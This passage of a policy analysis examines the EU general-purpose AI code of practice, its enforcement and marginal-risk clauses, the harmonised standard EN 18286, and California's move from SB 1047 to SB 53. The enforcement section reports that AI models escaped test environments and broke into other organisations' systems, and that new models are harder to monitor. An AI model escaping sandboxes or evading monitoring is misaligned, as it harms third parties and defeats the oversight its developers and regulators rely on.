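The code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish their frameworks. Under the code, companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy but need only publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This strengthens the regulator's position but not that of journalists or independent researchers. For companies covered by both the code and California's SB 53, the publication duty in SB 53 partly makes up for this.

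The chapter is also closer to the principles that Schuett and colleagues recommended than to detailed rules. Companies must take "appropriate" measures throughout, and their evaluations must be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by pointing out that all its competitors use the same one. But to enforce this standard, the AI Office needs staff who know where the forefront is.

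Judged by who sets the thresholds, the code adopts the outline of the developers' frameworks. Unlike at Seoul, independent drafters mediated between the industry and the authority, and they used that role to add many more obligations to the outline than the governments at Seoul had.

### Who signed, and the complaints about the process

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate. This was unsurprising, because the Commission had picked the experts, the AI Office had run the process, and a negative finding would have left the Commission to write common rules from scratch just as the duties began to apply.

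OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Under the Commission's rules, it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. xAI's choice suggests that the safety provisions were not the hardest part of the code for an American developer to accept.

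Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The code's provisions on external evaluation are the best evidence for his position. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations without saying who must carry them out, and recital 114, which helps to interpret it, mentions "internal or independent external testing". A company that tested its models thoroughly with its own staff could reasonably claim to satisfy the Act while falling short of the code.

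Signing the code is voluntary, which is the usual defence of it. Article 56 also directs the drafters to cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risks, which they could hardly have done without adding detail that the Act lacks. The first defence has become weaker since 2025. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that using external experts to test a very capable model is an obligation under the AI Act. She may have been speaking loosely. But if her remark reflects how the AI Office reads Article 55, a commitment that companies could decline in 2025 now applies to all of them, including Meta.

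Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, made the opposite complaint in April 2025. They argued that the large developers had privileged access because they could discuss the text with the chairs in separate workshops, while hundreds of other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. They thought the drafts had become weaker as a result.

When it set up the process, the AI Office had explained that providers got these workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them, and that it would share minutes with the other participants. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". The unequal access was therefore lawful, but it could still have been harmful.

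It is harder to establish whether the access changed the text. The drafters moved discrimination off the compulsory list, which many companies probably welcomed, but there was also a decent legal argument for moving it. They kept external evaluation against the industry's wishes, and that provision would probably have been the first to go if the workshops had given developers control over the drafting. Developers may still have won concessions in the many places where the word "appropriate" now appears.

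### Changing the code by interpreting it

The text has not changed since July 2025, but its interpretation is still developing. In a recital, signatories accept that they will interpret the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office. The Commission says it will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, but issuing guidance is quicker because it doesn't require new signatures.

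Much of this work happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up in February 2026 and chairs. At its third meeting, members discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher risk levels and which scenarios to use in tests for harmful manipulation, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. In October 2026 the European Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It ends with a detailed checklist for providers, which makes a fairly general duty more specific but is not binding.

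The most important interpretation so far concerns marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards when competitors have already released similarly risky models. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

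Such clauses take different forms. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it acknowledged the change publicly, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Meta's 2025 framework builds the comparison into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. In 2023, Anthropic ruled out comparisons with rivals' models, but its current policy allows them.

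Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe. Its new model would create a 2% chance if it were the only one of its kind. But a rival has already released a similar model that people could misuse instead, so the new release would raise the total chance only from 2% to 2.2%. The company must add safeguards or wait if it counts the whole 2%, but it can go ahead if it counts only the extra 0.2%. If five more companies each reasoned the same way, together they would raise the total to 3.2%, although none of them would have exceeded its own limit.

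Defenders of these clauses reply that a cautious company achieves little by holding back in this situation, because it gives up customers, and perhaps influence over later rules, for a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. This is a serious argument if the estimate is right. But the company making the estimate benefits from a low figure, and it usually knows much less about its rival's model than about its own.

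Under the code, a company may go ahead only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. This most naturally means that the company must count the whole 2% chance of a catastrophe that its model could cause. A lawyer could argue for counting only 0.2%, because the rest of the danger would exist without the model. The code does allow some comparisons with other models. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed. It is also exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one anyone can download, which makes sense because thieves gain little from stealing a worse model than they can get for free. Neither comparison implies that a company may release a dangerous model because another dangerous model exists.

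The AI Office's statement therefore requires companies to narrow their frameworks, because a signatory can no longer treat a competitor's release as an ordinary reason to relax its safeguards. The statement may also be a small concession, since the stricter reading of the code would rule out marginal-risk clauses entirely, and the AI Office has accepted that they are sometimes allowed.

The practical effect depends on what counts as exceptional. If several companies release models of similar capability every few months, as they did in 2026, it is normal to have a competitor with weaker safeguards. A company that relied on its clause then would be using it routinely, and the AI Office could object. But a remark at a meeting is weaker than formal guidance, and a signatory may withdraw from the code at any time. It would then have to defend its marginal-risk argument under Article 55 alone,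 which also requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office used the time for technical discussions with providers about their safety practices. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the office access to a new cyber model, but Anthropic had not agreed to give it access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the EU depended on companies volunteering access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos without a comparable law.

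Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must grant access for an evaluation and how the Commission may appoint outside experts to help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

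The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

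One set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal discussions. Other accounts give "more than 30" as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer about safety. Each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

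The Commission sent a second round of questions on 6 November, to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Over the summer, models from both companies had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, most notably, in OpenAI's case, those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

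Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The code gives a company five days to report a cyber breach, but the five days begin only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that monitors its agents badly can therefore report a breach more than five days after it happened and still meet the deadline, although it may be breaking other commitments on monitoring and security.

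Officials were still analysing the August answers when the November questions went out. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and investigations as a possible next one. Three European organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further. In an open letter, they urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

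That capacity is still small compared with the companies'. The AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, and they also worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the Act. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will mostly judge evidence that the developers selected.

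### Models that are still in testing

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and the law is least clear about models at that stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model, however dangerous. Virkkunen maintains that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and the Commission's guidelines define the life cycle as starting with the main training run.

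Signatories have accepted the Commission's view, since they agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout development and to report serious incidents at any stage, but the code's most demanding requirements come late. During training, a company needs to run only lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it chooses. It must complete the full assessment, with external evaluators, before putting the model on the market, and the AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. A company could therefore run a highly capable model internally for months, with access to tools and perhaps to the internet, before any outsider examined it.

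The code's safeguard for this period requires signatories to isolate models in sandboxes, or use another measure that achieves the same purpose, to stop the models from copying themselves out, but the sandboxes failed in the summer. The Commission's strongest remedies are orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and these would not have helped much either, because a model still in testing has no customers to withdraw it from.

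## European standards for the AI Act: the case of EN 18286

The code of practice covers general-purpose models only until European standards exist. For high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, the EU relies on harmonised standards from the start. These are technical standards that the Commission requests from a European standards organisation and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow them gain a presumption of conformity, which the code cannot give, so an authority that doubts their compliance has to disprove it.

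EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems meet the law. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since December 2023, and adopting it would have been much quicker than writing a new one. But the Commission had told the European drafters that the international standard did not fit the Act, so they wrote their own.

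### From request to citation

The Commission starts the procedure with a standardisation request that lists the legal requirements the standards must cover. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, it sent the first request on AI to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. They were free to decline but accepted. The request covered ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

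CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. The committee had 195 eligible participants in spring 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

European Commission officials attend the meetings but have no vote and may not draft. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials were registered as observers. They help the experts understand the law, and they point out problems that would otherwise lead the Commission to refuse a finished standard. Such problems were common when the Commission left the checking to outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed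 every draft standard for the Act.

In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the 2023 request, the European Commission says it wants public authorities to take part at all stages "in order to avoid ex-post objections to and modifications of harmonised standards". The procedure is designed to produce anticipatory modification, in the sense used earlier.

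A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Adam Leon Smith, the project editor of EN 18286, writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National standards bodies had twelve weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that any stakeholder in a participating country could comment too, even one outside its national standards body. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital rules.

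The Commission then assesses whether the standard covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover and, if satisfied, cites it. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The Commission can choose to cite only parts of a standard, in which case providers get no presumption of conformity for the rest. There is no report of a partial citation for EN 18286, but only the text of the decision is conclusive. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

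The scope of the presumption of conformity is less clear. In its 2025 request, the Commission describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system itself, but EN 18286 deals with Article 17, on the provider's management. Before the standard was published, Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims slightly less, promising companies a clearer route to showing conformity, "especially Article 17".

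### What ISO/IEC 42001 lacked

ISO/IEC 42001 came from a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, rather than from a single developer. Experts from industry work on the committee alongside others, and company staff have had prominent roles. An IBM employee edited the committee's standard on AI terminology, and a Microsoft employee edited its framework for machine learning, according to the JTC 21 work plan in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

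The Europeans at first expected to use ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported that they had given it the highest priority when they began work on the Commission's request. JTC 21 preferred international standards wherever possible, to save time and to keep European rules close to those elsewhere. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had also given some grounds for optimism. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023), published in May 2023, found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of what the Act would require.

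In May 2024, the AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. By the end of August, JTC 21 had marked the standard's adoption "Will not be harmonised by the EC" in its work plan and was drafting a new European standard on quality management. The committee also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context.

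The JRC's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* gives the fullest explanation. Its central complaint is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Suppose a company's hiring software unfairly ranks older applicants lower and they never find out. The company may face little risk of a lawsuit or of losing customers. A manager who looks only at the company's objectives could therefore reasonably give the problem low priority, even though the harm to the applicants is just as serious as if they had known.

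The brief also objects that international standards mainly cover the organisation, whereas the Act regulates products. A company can have excellent general procedures and still sell a bad system. European standards therefore had to cover each system from its first design to its use by customers, with requirements clear enough for someone else to check that they were met.

The brief is not an official position, but the European Commission later gave much the same reason for requesting a new standard: the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. CEN-CENELEC has been less explicit about the faults of ISO/IEC 42001. Its committee JTC 21 described the standards it develops itself in general terms, as a way to fill gaps between the Act and the available ISO documents.

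The British standards body BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with six duties under Article 17. It found that the international standard does not cover three of them: a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities and the outside bodies that assess some systems. The standard partly covers the other three. For monitoring after release, for example, it includes an evaluation of the organisation's performance, while the Act requires a provider to monitor the system it has sold.

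The main differences, as JRC, BSI and Smith describe them, are these:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems for the EU market |
| Risks that come first | Risks to the organisation's objectives | Risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Main object | The organisation and its processes | Each AI system throughout its life |
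| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls from a list | The provider may not choose arbitrarily |
| Link to the Act | No counterpart to several duties in Article 17 | Written to cover Article 17 |

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in emphasis in how they treat risk. According to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a catalogue entry that reprints the standard's scope, ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", and also to help it meet regulatory requirements and its obligations to interested parties. A conscientious company could use the standard to protect job applicants.

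The freedom to select controls was probably a more serious obstacle. It suits a voluntary standard, because different organisations, such as a hospital and a games studio, need different measures. But a presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the authorities. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, and only some, such as certain makers of biometric identification systems, need an outside assessor. If the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, a provider could have left out an inconvenient control and declared itself compliant, and an authority would have had to prove otherwise.

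The argument for adopting the international standard anyway is that a separate European one raises companies' costs. Companies that sell worldwide now have two management standards to follow, and those that had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 have to repeat some of the work. A European supplement to the existing text might also have closed the gaps faster. The drafters partly addressed this objection. *prEN 18286*, in the copy from the Greek standards body ELOT, has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and Smith mentions notes for companies that already use the international standard. Another annex explains how to consult affected people about fundamental rights, which suggests that a supplement would have had to add substantially to the international standard.

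This case is better described as anticipatory modification than as replacement. A new text did take the place of an existing one, but CEN and CENELEC never submitted ISO/IEC 42001 for citation, and the Commission didn't write EN 18286. The evidence for anticipatory modification is unusually good. The AI Office gave its signal in May 2024, and within months the committee changed its plan towards what the Commission wanted. The international committee, which does not need the Commission's approval, left its own standard unchanged.

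### How much influence the companies had

The choice of EN 18286 is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that industry writes Europe's AI standards, because the Commission got what it wanted on the most important question. It is much weaker evidence about industry's influence on individual clauses. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also criticised the drafting of the code of practice, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. Officials had already told the group that they held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

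Who writes the standards matters more for AI than for most products. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights. An engineer from a lift manufacturer knows a lot about how strong a cable should be, but an engineer from a software company, whose employer may have an interest in the answer, has no similar authority on how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable.

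Other groups also took part, including ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation and contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But without affiliations or minutes, nobody outside the committee can tell which company or consumer group was responsible for a weak or strong clause. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

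The Commission answers that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity, and that the Commission has no power over a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law. This is a fair account of its formal powers but a weaker defence against a demand for openness, since the Commission decides which of these private standards have legal effect.

### Common specifications and the missed deadlines

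The Commission can write the technical requirements itself, in what the Act calls common specifications. Article 41, as passed in 2024, allows this if the standards organisations decline a request, miss its deadline, or produce standards that don't comply with the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. A provider that follows common specifications would still get a presumption of conformity, but companies would lose their part in the drafting.

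In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, which gave the Commission grounds to use this power. The JRC brief attributed the delays to the difficulty of agreeing on new standards and their scope, and nothing suggests that companies stalled on purpose. The Commission's own demands probably caused some of the delay, because dropping ISO/IEC 42001 meant drafting a standard from scratch.

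In June 2025, the Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, and required progress reports every three months. EN 18286 entered public enquiry two months after that deadline and was adopted more than ten months after it. The committee meanwhile strictly limited the time for resolving comments. The Commission apparently wrote no common specifications on quality management, although the missed deadline would have helped to justify them.

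It proposed to postpone the duties instead. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) noted these delays of sixteen and twelve months before the dates were finally adopted. The late standards were part of the reason. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the lack of finished guidance and harmonised standards was making the original date unrealistic for many businesses.

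A late standard strengthens the Commission if the legal deadline holds, and the drafters if it does not. When the deadline holds, the delay hurts companies. On the original timetable, providers of hiring software would have had to interpret Article 17 without a cited standard for ten weeks, and for longer on topics where standards were still missing. Company experts who expect this have a good reason to finish the standard and to give the Commission what it wants.

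But refusing a standard also becomes harder for the Commission as the date approaches. Suppose that, on the earlier scale, the Commission wants a rule at 7 and the drafters deliver a standard at 4. If the duties begin next month, a refusal would leave every provider without guidance. That might be as bad for the Commission as a standard four points from its preference, so it would accept the 4, which is only three points away. With sixteen more months, a refusal might be only as bad as a standard two points away, because the committee would have time to revise the text or the Commission to write its own. The drafters would then have to offer at least 5.

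The Omnibus therefore probably helped the Commission on the content of the remaining standards, and it certainly helped companies on timing by giving them at least another year without the duties. The Commission's benefit depends on whether it is willing to refuse a standard. The drafters have some reason to doubt that it is, because the Commission moved the law's dates when they missed the deadline, and they may expect it to do the same in 2027.

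EN 18286 shows little sign that the Commission had to accept whatever text it was offered. The drafters had accepted the Commission's main demand in 2024, with plenty of time left, and officials had followed the text ever since. A late draft on a subject where the experts and the Commission still disagreed would be a harder test of whether the Commission could insist on its demands.

### General-purpose models

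Neither of the Commission's requests for AI standards covers the duties on general-purpose models. The JRC brief describes those duties as excluded from the first request, and all ten topics in the 2025 request concern high-risk systems. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore still cannot gain a presumption of conformity with those duties, which only such a standard could provide.

A developer of general-purpose models may still have to deal with the new standards. The brief for the standards asks the drafters to cover high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model. A company that builds hiring software on Claude or GPT can use EN 18286 to organise its testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and it will need information from the model's developer to do that well. But the standard covers how the company manages its hiring software, and does not settle whether the model's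 developer set its own risk thresholds at the right level.

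## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it, so legislators have to guess what he will accept. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which leaves far more to the developers.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The version analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required developers to set up a governance programme before training such a model, and to assess the finished model's risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed yearly certifications from developers, according to the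 Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The bill's term for such a plan was "safety and security protocol". On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that these protocols were broadly similar to its own policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which tie safeguards to risk thresholds.

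But a company decides for itself whether its framework is good enough. Under SB 1047, the testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed. The bill therefore kept the structure of the companies' frameworks but gave the state final authority to decide whether their content was adequate.

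### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic opposed SB 1047 as then drafted and offered to support it if legislators made all the changes it requested. It wanted the bill to require every large developer to publish a safety protocol but let each company decide what the protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies that had no protocol, did not follow the one they had or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

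Anthropic's main reason was its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting its policy, and applying it to the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. The company thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do worse, and might lock the industry into poor practices.

Legislators amended the bill in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had suggested.

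| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Legislators abolished it but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, false or ignored protocols and imminent risks | Enforcement became much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek a court order to enforce the whole bill |
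| Let the quality of a protocol count in deciding liability | The bill did so |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No change that satisfied Anthropic |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | No change that satisfied Anthropic |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | No change that satisfied Anthropic |

The audits also remained. Developers would not have had to follow an auditor's recommendations, but the Government Operations Agency could have set binding requirements for the auditors. Anthropic worried that badly designed audits would miss the core safety questions. It still concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

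OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create an uncertain legal environment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Google and Meta also raised concerns. National rules would suit national risks better, and Anthropic agreed in principle. But Congress had no comparable law close to passage, so in practice waiting for one meant having no rule, at least for some time. Anthropic told Newsom that it did not expect Congress to act soon enough.

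### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

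Newsom was open to regulating frontier models. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, that bad actors should face "clear and enforceable" consequences, and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. This last point contradicts OpenAI's argument.

A governor who expects a better bill later can veto one that he prefers to having no rule. This could explain Newsom's veto, which is otherwise slightly puzzling in the model of proposal and refusal. Suppose that he wanted a rule at 4 on the earlier scale of strictness and that SB 1047 stood at 7. Having no rule would leave him four points from his preference and signing would leave him only three, so he would sign if this were the only bill. But if he expected the legislature to send him a bill at 4 the next year, and a year's delay was as bad for him as one point, then a veto would leave him the equivalent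 of one point from his preference, compared with three if he signed.

### From the experts' report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favoured greater transparency, an incident reporting system, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations.

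Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). At that point the bill was still about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the experts reported, Wiener added duties for developers. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, amendments on 5 September gave the bill its final form. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

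Legislators cited the governor's report twice in the opening findings of SB 53 and copied several of its principles almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the bill's text. One copied sentence names whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but omits third-party evaluations, which the experts had also listed in the report. Legislators also removed a section on third-party audits from the bill in September, before it reached Newsom.

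The two bills differ on nearly every point that the companies had disputed.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Mandatory | None, but developers must describe how they use third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
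| Duties before harm | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a framework, follow it and be honest about it |
| Who sets risk thresholds | The developer, but it must meet the standard of reasonable care | The developer |
| Liability after a catastrophe | The quality of the protocol counts | No special rule |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, a first violation could have cost $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

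SB 53 is a case of anticipatory modification. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a clear sign of refusal, and the legislature moved the new bill closer to his position. The bill is openly based on his experts' report. It also requires a state department to reconsider the law's main definitions every year, which meets his demand for rules that keep pace with the technology.

SB 53 does not address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, which was its size threshold. The bill keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Legislators noted in the findings that smaller developers might need a law later. They dropped audits, broad duties of care and a new state board instead. Newsom had not singled out any of these in his veto message, although his complaint about strict standards comes close. His signature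 on a bill with the same size threshold suggests that the threshold had not been decisive, or that the burden on companies had mattered more than he said. Legislators seem to have judged his position partly by what the industry had opposed.

SB 53 is also closer than the amended SB 1047 to what Anthropic requested in July 2024. As Anthropic asked, companies decide what their frameworks contain, keep unredacted copies for five years, and have 15 days to report most incidents. McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it.

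Legislators left out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, the link between a weak protocol and liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned Newsom in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their declared practices but doesn't penalize them for declaring weak ones.

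### How SB 53 works

The law's full duties apply to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

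A large developer must first write a framework covering ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The company has to describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no standard for a good approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same point in its analysis of the bill, noting that it only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

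The company must then publish the framework on its website. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but must explain what kind of information it has removed and why.

From that point the developer has to follow its own framework. For example, if the framework says that outside experts will test every model that reaches its second tier for biological weapons, the Attorney General can sue the developer for skipping a test. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, a limit that the law firm O'Melveny cites from the statute. No California law of 2025 requires such tests, so a competitor that never promised them can skip them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the largest developers.

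By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

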